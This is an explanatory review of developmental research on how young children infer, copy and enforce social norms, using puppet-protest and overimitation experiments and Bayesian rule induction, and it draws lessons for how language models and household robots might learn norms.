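# Children's norm learning as a model for AI systems that learn social norms

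## What social norms are, how children's grasp of them is measured, and where AI systems get theirs

A social norm is a group's shared standard for what people ought or ought not to do. People follow norms when they queue at a till, keep a promise or wear dark clothes to a funeral, and they show disapproval when somebody ignores one. Any such response, from a frown to a fine, is a sanction, and sanctioning someone for a breach is called enforcing the norm. Children begin to pick up norms in their first years, and by about three they object when someone else breaks one. Researchers who build robots and AI agents have become interested in how children learn norms, because those of a household or a workplace are too many and too local to write down in full in advance.

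The idea of modelling a machine on a child goes back to the British mathematician Alan Turing. In his 1950 essay *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind instead of an adult's, and then educating it. He expected to teach it partly through rewards and punishments, and thought it would also need instruction in some symbolic language.

### Norms and mere regularities

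The word "norm" has two senses that are easy to confuse. If most people in a village go to the bakery on Saturday mornings, going is the norm in the statistical sense, but people who stay at home have done nothing wrong. Schmidt and Rakoczy (2023) set this sense aside in their review of the developmental research, *Children's Acquisition and Application of Norms*, and say that norms in the proper sense have four features.

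A norm sets a standard of correctness that an act can meet or fail to meet. It also has normative force, meaning that it gives people a reason to act. People can defy this force, unlike gravity, and "ought" makes sense only where they could do otherwise. Norms are also general. The rule about queuing applies to any customer in any shop, whereas a taste for tea gives nobody grounds to object when a neighbour drinks coffee. Finally, norms depend on context. Players may use their hands in handball but not in football. Generality and context-dependence are compatible because a norm binds everyone within its scope (the people, acts and situations it covers) but doesn't necessarily apply outside it.

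The difference between a norm and a regularity is clearest when an expectation fails. Schmidt and Rakoczy compare a descriptive expectation to a weather forecast, which is supposed to match the world. If someone expects a neighbour to go to the bakery on Saturday and the neighbour stays home, the prediction was wrong. But if the neighbour goes and pushes into the queue, the neighbour is at fault, and people are still expected to wait their turn. A learner who has only noticed what people usually do would be surprised by the queue-jumper but would have no reason to complain.

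Norms also differ in where their authority comes from. A convention is a norm that could have been different without harm. Mourners, for example, wear black in some countries and white in others. A moral norm, such as the rule against taking another child's lunch, concerns harm, fairness or rights, and people usually think it applies even if a group has agreed otherwise. A norm of instrumental rationality concerns how to achieve a goal, so someone who wants to get home quickly ought to take the shorter road. This "ought" comes from the person's own goal, which no group needs to share. Many everyday rules are mixtures. Queuing in a shop is partly a convention, because the shop could serve people by ticket number instead, but pushing in is also unfair. A child watching an adult do something odd may find it hard to tell these kinds of norm apart, since the odd step could be a clumsy means to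 a goal or an unfamiliar custom.

### How psychologists measure a child's grasp of a norm

Watching whether children comply with a norm is the simplest way to measure their grasp of it, and the least informative. In work published in 1932, the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget observed children playing marbles to see whether they kept to the rules. But a child who happens to do what a norm requires looks the same as one who acts because of the norm. A toddler who pushes a pawn one square forward on a chessboard, for example, has made a legal move but may know nothing about chess.

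Piaget therefore also questioned the children, and interviews have been common in the field ever since. A researcher describes a transgression and asks whether it was okay, and why. Using this method, Elliot Turiel and others found that preschoolers already distinguish between types of norm, for instance by judging some breaches to be more serious or some rules to apply more widely. But infants cannot answer such questions, and Schmidt and Rakoczy add that a correct answer shows that a child knows a norm but not that the child feels bound by it.

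To test whether children think a norm applies to others, many researchers watch for protest when someone breaks it. In a typical experiment, an adult shows a child of two or three a new activity with unfamiliar objects, often as a game with rules, and the child has a turn. In single-demonstration experiments, the adult performs only one act and doesn't explain it. A puppet, worked by another experimenter, then joins in and does the activity differently, which does the child no harm. The researchers record and code the child's response. A shout of "stop!" might express only what the child wants. Saying that this is not how the game goes, or trying to teach the puppet the right way, appeals to a standard that binds the puppet too. To rule out simple surprise, experimenters can compare the child's response with that in a condition where the puppet does the same thing but breaks no rule.

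In *Puppet studies present clear and distinct windows into the child's mind*, Rakoczy (2022) gives practical reasons for using a puppet as the rule-breaker. The rule-breaker has to follow a script, which rules out most other children, and must not be an adult, whose authority might keep the child quiet. Ethics also limit how far a researcher can train one child to act a part in front of another. Rakoczy thought robots were not yet responsive enough.

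Protest is strong evidence that a child grasps the norm, but silence shows very little, because the child may be shy, may not care, or may not have understood that there was a norm. The share of children who protest is therefore best treated as a lower bound on the share who grasp the norm. If one group protests more than another, the groups may differ in boldness rather than in their grasp of the norm.

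With infants, researchers rely on indirect signs, such as how long a baby looks at an event, which of two characters it reaches for, or whether its pupils widen. Around their first birthday, infants expect different people to use the same word for the same object, but not to share the same tastes. Schmidt and Rakoczy regard this as only a precursor to understanding norms. A baby who looks longer at an unusual act expected something else, but researchers cannot tell from looking time alone whether it expected what people usually do or what they ought to do.

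### Doubts about puppets

Some psychologists doubt that children's behaviour towards puppets reveals much about their behaviour towards people. In *Theory of puppets?*, Packer and Moreno-Dulcey (2022) criticise research that uses puppets, toys and fictional characters to study how children understand other people's minds, rights and responsibilities. One of their concerns is that the test situation is too unlike ordinary life, a problem called low ecological validity. A published reply, *Theory of puppets or theory of mind?* (2022), argues that the critics misunderstand how children interpret puppets.

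Rakoczy concedes that children know a puppet is not real but argues that this does not invalidate studies that use puppets. Someone who counts carrots drawn on a screen uses the same number concepts as someone counting carrots in a garden. In the same way, he argues, a child who corrects a puppet uses its ordinary concept of a rule while pretending. This is a good argument about which concepts children use, but a weaker one about how often they act on them, since pretending shields the child from real consequences and telling off a toy may take less nerve than telling off a classmate. Rakoczy also helped develop the protest method, so he is defending his own evidence. *Puppets as symbols in early development*, a review of both sides, likewise concludes that symbolic stimuli do not by themselves threaten validity, but it focuses on how children interpret such stimuli, a question the debate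 tends to skip.

Studies that directly compare puppets with human partners have mixed results. In *Children Overimitate Adults and Peers More Than Puppets* (2022), 72 German children aged about four and a half to six and a half watched a model perform steps that did nothing to achieve the goal. They copied more of these steps from an adult or another child than from a puppet. But when 144 German children between three and a half and four and a half interacted with puppets, peers and adults, their responses on tests of norms varied little with the partner, even though they credited the puppets with less of a mind. Puppets therefore seem more reliable for showing that a child can apply a norm than for measuring how readily the child adopts one from someone else.

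In 2007 Kiley Hamlin and colleagues reported that babies prefer a character who helps another up a hill to one who pushes it back. Because later attempts to repeat the result disagreed, many laboratories ran a joint preregistered test, which they describe in *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. It is the best-known replication project in this area. PsyPost's *Are babies moral blank slates?* counts the outcome as a failure to replicate, but notes that other replications have succeeded and that the joint project showed babies a video with digital characters, whereas earlier experimenters performed a live puppet show. The result weakens claims about a moral sense in the first year, but it does not bear on the evidence from three-year-olds, who say aloud that a puppet is playing the game wrong.

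### Where language models get their norms

A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is first exposed to norms through text. Developers train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing. That writing describes what people do and includes complaints, apologies, advice columns and rulebooks, so the model is trained on descriptions of acts alongside the words people use to condemn or excuse them.

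A second stage uses reinforcement learning, which means training by trial, error and reward. An agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number. It then adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to maximise the expected value of its total reward over time, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in a shared environment. Because a reward is only a number, a robot that loses a point for breaking a vase and a point for interrupting a guest receives the same signal both times. When a penalty arrives late, the algorithm must also identify which of many earlier actions caused it.

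For language models, the reward usually comes from people's judgments, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers to the same request. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r, so that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)). Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers. In 2022 researchers at the AI company Anthropic introduced a variant, Constitutional AI, that starts from a written list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own drafts using those principles. A model then judges which of two answers fits the principles better, and these judgments replace many of the human comparisons.

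These stages resemble a child's learning only loosely, with text as overheard talk, ratings as correction and principles as instruction. Playmates correct a child on the spot for an act in a situation they share, while a rater compares two texts on behalf of communities the model may never interact with. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) makes the related objection that both RLHF and Constitutional AI aim at a target developers fix in advance, whereas the norms of real groups keep changing.

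### How well models predict familiar norms

Language models do impressively well at predicting norms that people have written about at length. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to get 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or reading in church. They used ratings from 555 people in the United States, each of whom had judged 50 scenarios on a scale from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). They then asked each of four language models to estimate the average American rating, five times per scenario, and averaged its answers. Finally, they calculated how far each model's estimates and each person's ratings were, on average, from the group's average ratings.

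| Model | Mean error (points) | People it outperformed | Same, with estimates rounded to whole numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Part of this margin comes from the design, because the models had to predict the average rating while the people gave their own. Someone who sincerely thinks that kissing at the movies is fine will give a rating far from the average without having misjudged what others think. Strimling and colleagues reply that people who rate appropriateness are largely reporting what they perceive as the common standard, but they accept that a fairer test would ask people to predict the average too.

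GPT-4.5 rated reading in church 2.73, against a human average of 6.43, perhaps because people thought of hymnals and scripture while the model's estimate reflected reading in general. It rated mumbling at the movies 1.27, against a human average of 4.00, although mumbling is the considerate way to talk in a cinema. The four models tended to err in the same direction (correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60), so pooling their answers would cancel only some of the errors.

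Models are less accurate at estimating how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), by three members of the same group, tested GPT-5 and three later models against ratings of 150 scenarios by more than 25,000 people in 90 societies. The models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. For a typical scenario, their estimates correlated only weakly with the actual ranking of societies, at 0.23 to 0.33 on average. They did better on kissing and flirting than on talking or reading a newspaper, and prompting in local languages helped a little. When the prompt named no country, each model's answers were closest or second closest to its own estimates for the United States. The human samples were mostly students and not nationally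 representative, though averages for students alone were almost identical to those for the full samples.

Gaps also appear when a model has to do more than rate an act. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2026) finds that models expect others to respond to a broken norm with more punishment and intervention, where people prefer restraint. *Where Norms and References Collide* tests whether models can use unstated norms to work out which object a speaker means during cleaning, tidying or serving, as when "the cup" means the clean one. Even the strongest models struggled to do this consistently.

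### Normative competence

All of these tests concern norms that predate the model and that people had written about. They don't show whether a system could join a group with unfamiliar rules and learn them there, as a child does on its first day at nursery. That requires what Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, and her colleagues call normative competence, the ability to detect sanctions, identify which acts drew them and adjust one's behaviour. A system could have a great deal of knowledge about norms but little of this competence.

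Wynn, Hadfield and colleagues tested whether AI agents can learn rules they couldn't already know. Two agents discuss hard exam questions and share their reasoning, and both follow an arbitrary rule, such as replacing "because" with the made-up word "brimble". A newcomer that follows the rule sees their reasoning, which raises its score on the questions. One that breaks the rule gets the reply "No response." Across 48 such rules, newcomers with only a memory of past discussions mostly failed to comply, even when they ran on a frontier model. Adding a component to work out and apply the rule improved compliance considerably, but the size of the improvement depended on the type of rule and the model behind the component.

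The test is strict in that an offender that gets "no response" has to work out what it did wrong, whereas an adult who corrects a three-year-old will often name the mistake or show the right way.

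## Inferring a norm from a single demonstration

Children also learn norms when nobody corrects them. They may see someone do something once and conclude that this is how people do it. In *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*, Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) tested how little evidence this takes. They ran two experiments, each with 48 German three-year-olds, and removed the usual hints that a rule exists. The adult never said that her way was the right one and didn't name the activity, and in the second experiment the objects she used were pieces of rubbish.

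### Tools and junk

Each child watched an adult perform four simple acts. In one, she held a piece of wood level and used its flat end to push an object forward. An experimenter then passed the objects to the child with the neutral remark "Now you can have that." Afterwards a puppet, which had been "asleep" during the demonstration, got much the same result by laying the wood on top of the object and pushing. The researchers counted in how many of the four trials the child protested.

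Each group of 16 children saw the action demonstrated in a different way. In the pedagogical condition, the adult made eye contact with the child and said "Look!" before she acted. In the intentional condition, a stranger who had been busy writing at a neighbouring table performed the same action for her own amusement and ignored the child. In the accidental condition, the stranger made the same movement without meaning to and said "Oops!"

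The tools in the first experiment came from the adult's own bag, so children might have thought she had chosen them for a purpose. In the second experiment, an experimenter found junk on the child's chair, dropped it into a trash bag and later announced that she had nothing else with her. An adult then took out objects such as a damaged snail shell and a bit of wood, laughed at them and pushed the shell along.

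| Demonstration | Mean trials with protest (of 4), tools from a bag | Mean trials with protest (of 4), junk from the trash |
|---|---|---|
| Pedagogical | 1.56 | 0.94 |
| Intentional | 1.13 | 0.81 |
| Accidental | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In both experiments children protested significantly more after the two deliberate demonstrations than after the accident, even though the accident involved the same objects, movement and outcome, and the puppet deviated from it in the same way. So it mattered to the children that the adult had meant to do what she did. If they had simply been objecting to anything that differed from what they saw first, or if the warm-up games, in which they practised correcting the puppet, had just made them critical of it, they would have protested about as much after the accident. The comparison can't show why the adult's intention mattered. A child might take a deliberate act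 as a rule, or only as what the grown-ups in the room wanted to see.

The measure was also fairly generous. Besides remarks that openly appeal to a standard, such as "You should not do it this way!", the researchers counted three kinds of response that do not: commands about how to push the object, wordless demonstrations of the first method, and tattling to the adult.

The group that protested most did so in only about 39% of trials, and no group reached 25% in trials with junk objects. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that some children were too shy to protest, and report similar rates from experiments in which adults had stated the norm. Protest gives only a lower bound on how many children saw a norm, so these figures don't show whether most of them did.

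The paper uses the term "promiscuous normativity" for the tendency to infer norms where none was indicated. It doesn't claim that children see a norm in every deliberate act. The acts in these experiments had no further purpose, so a child could easily assume that the way they were done was the point.

### Which cues matter

The 2016 experiments followed up a puzzle from an earlier study. *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello, 2011) tested 64 three-year-olds and varied two aspects of an adult's behaviour. The adult either addressed the child by name and made eye contact, or sat apart and ignored everyone. He also either seemed to recognise the objects and know what to do with them, or said "Huh, what's that?" and shrugged as he improvised. The action was the same in each case, for example using a suction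 head to push a block along a board into a gutter. The puppet then tipped the board so that the block slid in.

Children protested much more often when the adult seemed to recognise the objects (in 2.47 of four trials, on average) than when he seemed to be making up the action (1.13). Whether he addressed the child made no difference. Among the children he addressed, 15 of 16 protested at least once if he seemed to know the objects, compared with nine of 16 if he didn't.

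Children also copied the confident adult more exactly, so they might have protested only because the puppet did something different from what they had just done. To test this, the researchers looked separately at trials in which the child had fully imitated the adult. Children still protested in 70% of those trials with the confident adult and 42% with the improvising one. But children who hadn't copied the action almost never protested, so copying and protest were related.

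These results count against a strong reading of natural pedagogy, the theory by psychologists Gergely Csibra and György Gergely that signals such as eye contact prompt a child to treat what follows as general knowledge. In the 2011 experiment, such signals were neither necessary nor sufficient for children to infer a norm. An adult's familiarity with an object may instead suggest that other people use it the same way, although it could equally reflect a private habit.

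It remained unclear why children protested against the puppet in about a quarter of trials after an improvised action. The researchers wondered whether children start out assuming that other people's acts follow norms, and proposed testing accidental acts next. In the later experiment with tools, the stranger's improvised but deliberate act drew the same average of 1.13.

Teaching may still affect how firmly a child holds on to a norm. In *Young children use pedagogical cues to modulate the strength of normative inferences* (Butler, Schmidt and colleagues, 2015), 48 three-year-olds saw an adult perform a new action either for their benefit or for her own. Five puppets then came in one after another and all did it the same way, which was different from the adult's. Each puppet therefore added to the evidence that the adult's way was not a rule.

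The two groups reacted alike to the first puppet. At the second, children who had received a demonstration protested in explicitly normative terms more often, on average 0.42 times across the two tasks against 0.13 in the other group. Milder protest was about equally common in both groups (0.58 against 0.54). From the third puppet on, the researchers found no significant effect of teaching. They had predicted the difference at the second puppet, which makes it more credible, but it is a small effect at one point in a sequence of five.

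The evidence that teaching makes no difference to the initial inference is also weaker than it looks. The 2016 experiment with tools had groups of 16, which are too small to show that two conditions are equal. Its 95% confidence interval is consistent with the stranger prompting anywhere from about 30% to 175% as much protest as the adult who taught.

### Copying steps that do nothing

The children in these experiments saw acts with no clear purpose. Everyday acts usually have one, and the learner has to work out which steps serve it. Psychologists have studied this with puzzle boxes. *‘Over-imitation’* (Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, 2019), a review of 54 published studies, traces the work to a 2005 experiment. An adult showed three- and four-year-olds and young chimpanzees how to get a treat out of a box, and included some steps that had no effect. When the box was opaque, both species tended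 to copy everything. When it was transparent and they could see which steps had no effect, the chimpanzees dropped those steps but the children kept performing them.

In 2007 Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil named this overimitation. In their experiments children first learned to identify "silly" steps reliably. The experimenter then told them not to do anything silly, but they still copied the useless steps. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) find it puzzling that older children do this, since infants already copy selectively and favour efficient means.

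Lyons and his co-authors thought that children automatically, and mistakenly, register each deliberate step by an adult as necessary for the result, even if it looks pointless. They tested this by having the adult perform the useless steps on a second container. In one condition a bridge connected it to the container with the reward. In the other the bridge was broken, so nothing done to the second container could affect the one with the reward. Five-year-olds, alone in the room, copied the steps when the bridge was whole. When it was broken, they did so no more often than in the baseline condition. A child who copied only to fit in should have copied in both conditions.

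In *The scope and limits of overimitation in the transmission of artefact culture* (Lyons, Damrosch and colleagues, 2011), the same group found that children kept performing the useless steps even while racing an orangutan puppet for the reward, and repeatedly lost as a result. The group took this as further evidence that children can't easily switch the error off. Hoehl and colleagues suggest that the children may have thought everyone, including the orangutan, ought to do it this way, and were playing fair.

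On the normative explanation of overimitation, children copy an unnecessary step because they think it is part of the activity. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013) tested this explanation in *Why do children overimitate?* They argued that watching children copy can't show why they do it, because a child who thinks the step is necessary, a child who wants to be like the adult and a child who thinks the step is part of the game will all perform it. The explanations predict different reactions when a puppet leaves the step out. A child who was mistaken about causes should learn from seeing the puppet succeed without the step, and a child who copied to bond with the adult has no reason to care what a puppet does. Only a child who thinks the step belongs to the activity should keep objecting.

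They tested 95 children aged about three or five on three games. In one, the adult turned a clock hand on a separate box, which did nothing, and then lifted some barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. For some children she stressed the method, first ringing the bell without the extra step and then announcing that she was going to "dax". For others she said only that she was going to ring the bells. The puppet later played once with the useless step and once without it.

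Every child copied the useless step in at least one game, and all but one still did so after seeing the puppet succeed without it. Children objected in 29% of the trials in which the puppet left out the step and hardly ever when the puppet included it. They objected more often when the adult had stressed the method, including after the bell had rung. Five-year-olds also tended to say that leaving out the step was incorrect, but three-year-olds' answers were no better than guesses.

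The protest is hard to explain by a causal mistake or by affiliation alone, but the children's own copying fits the normative account less well. Keupp and colleagues expected the emphasis on method to increase copying as well as protest, but copying was equally common in both groups. Copying also fell slightly after the puppet showed that the step was unnecessary. Perhaps some children perform a useless step for the sake of the game and others because they aren't sure it is useless.

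There is also evidence for the affiliation explanation. In one experiment that Hoehl and colleagues describe, children watched two adults open a container, one of whom added useless steps. After one adult left, children tended to use the method of the adult who stayed, even though both adults had got the reward.

Much of the disagreement between experiments may be due to whether an adult stayed in the room. The children who ignored the disconnected container were alone and had been told to avoid silly actions. In other experiments, children copied equally disconnected steps while an adult was present. Hoehl and colleagues conclude that no single mechanism produces over-imitation, and that the influence of causal uncertainty and social motives varies with the situation. Children don't copy useless steps that the adult marks as accidental, which matches the "Oops!" result in the norm experiments.

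Other experiments also give mixed evidence on whether children copy useless steps because they think the steps work. In *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, 62% of children over-imitated at least once, although the objects were familiar and left little room for confusion. Children who copied a useless step later rated it as more irrational than children who skipped it did, the opposite of what we would expect if they had mistaken it for a useful one. However, *Carry-over effects of tool functionality and previous unsuccessfulness increase overimitation in children* reports more copying when the same tool is used for the useful and the useless steps, and after earlier failure. Both effects make sense if children are partly unsure what works.

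*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children’s Imitation* predicted that children aged three to six would see a stronger norm when two people performed the useless step together, but the children copied it equally often after joint and individual demonstrations. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* offers a possible reason for such mixed results. Children in that study copied kind and unkind models alike at first, and preferred the kind one only once they knew that the task had several solutions. This would fit an account in which children first copy fairly indiscriminately and make social choices later.

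In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, both children and adults who didn't know they were in an experiment copied a stranger's useless steps at high rates. The paper considers social explanations hard to apply here because the stranger wasn't interacting with anyone. It discusses a strategy of copying everything first and dropping what turns out to be unnecessary. This is sensible for a learner who can't see how most things work, as long as the learner later drops the unnecessary steps.

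### What a machine can take from one demonstration

Engineers often train robots from demonstrations because showing a task is easier than writing down every movement. In the simplest method, behavioural cloning, they record each situation s that a demonstrator met and the demonstrator's action a. They then adjust a policy π, which assigns probabilities to actions, to make the recorded actions as likely as possible by maximising the sum of log π(a|s) over the recording.

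This sum does not separate the purpose of an act from its incidental features. If a person taps the lid of a jar before unscrewing it, the tap is as much a part of the target as the turn. Recording more people might make the tap drop out as noise, but a useless habit that everyone shares would remain. With only one recording, the policy might just as easily associate turning the lid with the colour of the table.

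Inverse reinforcement learning is closer to what children seem to do. It looks for the reward function that best explains the demonstrator's behaviour. Researchers commonly assume that the demonstrator chooses action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s,a)), where Q(s,a) is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking that action and β sets how reliably the demonstrator picks the better option.

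Suppose tapping takes one unit of effort and does nothing to open the jar. If only the open jar carried reward, then with β = 3 the demonstrator would be about 20 times less likely to tap first than to go straight to the lid (e³ ≈ 20). So when the demonstrator taps, the algorithm shifts towards reward functions that assign reward to the tap itself. The assumption that people act efficiently thus leads a robot to treat an effortful but useless step as meaningful, even though the same assumption should let it discard useless steps.

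The inference depends on the assumption that the demonstrator chose the act. Three-year-olds discount an act when the demonstrator says "Oops!", but the formula above treats every recorded movement as a choice. An engineer would have to add a way to recognise accidents, for example from the demonstrator's gaze or a startled remark.

Even a correctly inferred reward function would not be a norm, because it describes what one person values, and the tap might be a private superstition. To infer that people ought to tap, and not just that this person wants to, a machine needs evidence that the practice is shared. In the 2011 experiment, the adult's confident manner gave children a hint that it was, though not a reliable one.

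A robot could leave out the tap to test whether the jar opens without it, but this wouldn't show whether a norm requires the tap. The children who watched the puppet ring the bell without the extra step had seen that the step was physically unnecessary, and many still considered it obligatory. A machine that drops every step without a physical effect will be efficient, but it will also drop customs such as saying grace before dinner. To learn whether a step is expected, it would have to ask people or watch how they respond when someone skips it.

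Language models face a similar problem when a prompt contains a single worked example. If the example answers a customer's complaint in three sentences and ends with the customer's first name, the model has to infer which of these features the user wants repeated. To test how models do this, researchers could adapt the children's experiments by placing a pointless step in the example, stating the goal, and marking the step as deliberate in some prompts and as a slip in others. They would then check whether the model repeats the step and, separately, whether it tells another agent that leaving the step out is wrong.

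The materials would have to be new, because the models' training data contains many descriptions of the puzzle boxes. A model that gives the right answer about a transparent box may only be repeating what psychologists have written about it.

### The cost of seeing norms everywhere

A learner starts with a prior, an expectation of how likely a deliberate act is to reflect a norm. If the prior is high, a single demonstration is enough, and a child can pick up table manners in an afternoon without anyone explaining them. Schmidt and Rakoczy suggest that promiscuous normativity may be useful because it lets children acquire a great many cultural practices quickly. However, the child will also infer norms that don't exist, such as rules about pushing snail shells.

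Whether copying too much is sensible depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Let p be the learner's probability that an act reflects a real norm, M the harm of missing a real norm and F the harm of following a false one. The learner should treat the act as a norm when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or equivalently when p is greater than F/(F + M). If needlessly tapping a jar has a harm of 1 and offending one's hosts has a harm of 9, the learner should tap whenever p is above 0.1, so copying too much is sensible in this case.

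If wrongly rebuking someone is as bad as letting a real breach pass, the threshold for correcting other people is 0.5, higher than for copying. A learner could therefore reasonably copy a step that it wouldn't demand of anyone else. The children in the experiment with the bell behaved roughly like this. Nearly all of them copied, but they protested in fewer than a third of the relevant trials. But shyness would produce the same pattern.

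Butler and colleagues point out that a child who wrongly corrects a playmate loses very little by then giving up, but risks anything from a mild rebuke to being left out by other children if they keep insisting. A robot or assistant might go longer without being corrected, especially if its users find it easier to put up with an odd habit than to explain it, and a company that installs the same model in thousands of homes may install the same false norm in all of them. This is a reason to let a machine copy harmless steps readily but require more than one demonstration before it tells a guest that they have opened the jar the wrong way.

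## Working out what the rule is and whom it binds

A learner that has noticed a norm still has to work out its content. Suppose a toddler eats a raspberry and a parent calls out "Don't!" The parent may object to red berries, to all berries, or to eating anything before dinner. The ban may cover only small children, or guests as well. Outside the law, people rarely spell out the full scope of a rule, as Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) point out in *Rational learners and parochial norms*. They cite research on family conversations in which young children seldom heard explicit instruction about moral rules, and when they did, it was mostly "no!" or "don't!" No one lists for children all the people and acts that a rule leaves out, either.

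Inferring a general rule from a few cases like these is called rule induction. Much recent work on how people do it uses Bayesian inference, a way of revising probabilities as evidence arrives.

### Why narrow rules gain on broad ones

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of candidate rules and gives each rule h a prior probability P(h). When it sees some examples D, it multiplies each prior by the likelihood P(D|h), which is the probability of seeing those examples if h were the real rule. It then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

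P(h|D) = P(D|h)P(h) / Σ P(D|h′)P(h′)

The sum runs over all the candidate rules h′. The left-hand side is the posterior probability, the learner's confidence in the rule after seeing the examples.

Suppose the examples are breaches picked at random from everything the rule forbids. If the rule covers |h| kinds of act, the probability of picking each kind is 1/|h|, so n examples that all fit the rule have a likelihood of (1/|h|)ⁿ. A narrow rule gives each act it covers a higher probability than a broad rule does, and this advantage multiplies with every example that fits. Psychologists call this the size principle. Intuitively, if a broad rule were in force, it would be a suspicious coincidence for every example to fit a much narrower one as well.

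Suppose the garden has eight kinds of berry, two of them red. The child learns of three violations, and in each one somebody ate a red berry. Under "no red berries", these examples have a likelihood of (1/2)³, or 1 in 8. Under "no berries", it is (1/8)³, or 1 in 512. The examples are therefore 64 times more likely under the narrow rule.

The child may have started out thinking the broad rule four times as likely as the narrow one, since parents don't often ban food by colour. With that prior, the factor of 64 in favour of the narrow rule becomes odds of 16 to 1, so the child should now be about 94% confident that only red berries are forbidden. The two rules would have been equally likely after the first breach, and the narrow one four times as likely after the second. A single rebuke over a blackberry would rule out the narrow rule, because "no red berries" gives that example a probability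 of zero.

This arithmetic depends on how the examples arose. If only the red berries are ripe in June, every breach in June will involve red berries whichever rule is in force, and the child would learn no more from a hundred examples than from one. The same is true if the child chooses what to eat and the parent reacts, since the parent would rebuke the child for eating a raspberry under either rule. In that case, the child could tell the rules apart by eating a blackberry and seeing whether the parent objects. An engineer who trains a household robot on a log of complaints faces this problem too, because the log mostly reflects what people in the house do often. A program that treats the log as a random sample of everything forbidden will infer rules that are too narrow.

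It is also uncertain how closely people follow the size principle in general. Peterson et al. (2017), in *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains*, describe it as an extra assumption that Bayesian theories need to explain how people generalise from several examples. They call its standing as a law of cognition "far from conclusive".

### Doing and allowing

Nichols, Kumar and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, used the size principle to explain why many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to let it happen. Some psychologists attribute such judgments to emotion, and others to an innate moral grammar, by analogy with the linguist Noam Chomsky's theory of language. Nichols and colleagues argue that children could learn the distinction from little evidence. A rule against causing an outcome forbids fewer things than a rule against causing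 or allowing it. If every breach a child hears about involves someone causing the outcome, the size principle favours the narrower rule.

*Learning social rules*, a 2016 post on the blog *Judgment Misguided*, describes the experiments, in which adult participants saw examples of a person breaking an unfamiliar rule by doing something that caused an outcome. They extended the rule to other acts with other outcomes, but counted failures to prevent an outcome as breaches only if the examples had included such failures.

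The size principle can't be the whole explanation, because one example was enough to produce this pattern. If a rule against both doing and allowing forbids twice as many things as a rule against doing alone, one example favours the narrower rule by only 2 to 1. In *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (2017), Ayars and Nichols accept that people are biased towards rules about acts, but suggest that the bias is learned. Most of the rules people meet concern what they do, so they come to expect the same of new rules. Ayars and Nichols call this kind of general expectation about rules an overhypothesis, and it works as a prior learned from experience. An innate bias would produce the same behaviour in adults, so the finding about single examples doesn't show whether the bias is learned or innate.

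*Learning social rules* raises a different objection. It accepts that reading a rule narrowly makes sense if the rule is arbitrary, but doubts that moral rules should be arbitrary in this way. Someone who asks what a rule is for can notice gaps where it fails to serve its purpose, such as a loophole in a law, and extend or amend it. Suppose a family scolds its robot three times for opening the garden gate, because the dog gets out. From these examples alone, the robot would learn not to open the gate, but it would not learn to close the gate when somebody else had left it open. It could work that out if it knew the rule was meant to keep the dog in.

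The size principle also ranks only the candidate rules a learner already has. Defenders of an innate moral grammar point to rules such as the duty to rescue and the ban on taking unreasonable risks, which people grasp although hardly anyone teaches them explicitly. A learner that can't yet formulate the idea of an unreasonable risk will not acquire it by counting examples.

*Reasoning Beyond Explicit Rules* (2026) examines how adults and children decide whether an act is allowed when no rule mentions it, and whether their inferences match what it calls closure principles. One such principle permits anything not explicitly prohibited, while another prohibits anything not explicitly permitted. Under the first principle, a cleaning robot that has only been told not to touch the piano could rearrange the letters on the desk.

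### Where a rule holds, and for whom

By age three, children can understand that a rule applies in one place and not another. Rakoczy, Brosche and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Young children's understanding of the context-relativity of normative rules in conventional games*. Familiar objects kept their ordinary use at one location but had a special function in a game at another. Three-year-olds protested when somebody used an object in the ordinary way at the game location, but not when somebody did the same thing at the other location. Two-year-olds did not reliably tell the two situations apart.

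Three-year-olds also take account of who is breaking the rule. In *Young children enforce social norms selectively depending on the violator's group affiliation* (2012), Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello found that the children protested against a harmful act whether the offender belonged to their own group or to another. With the rules of a game, the children corrected only members of their own group. A child might not correct an outsider because the rule doesn't bind outsiders, or because an outsider can't be expected to know it. Both reasons are sensible, but they have different consequences, since someone who merely doesn't know a rule can be taught it.

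Children may also distinguish conventional from moral norms when they teach them to others. In *Children Intend to Teach Conventional but Not Moral Norms Selectively to Ingroup Members*, Karadağ and Soley report that Turkish five- and six-year-olds preferred to teach conventions to members of their own group but showed no such preference for moral norms.

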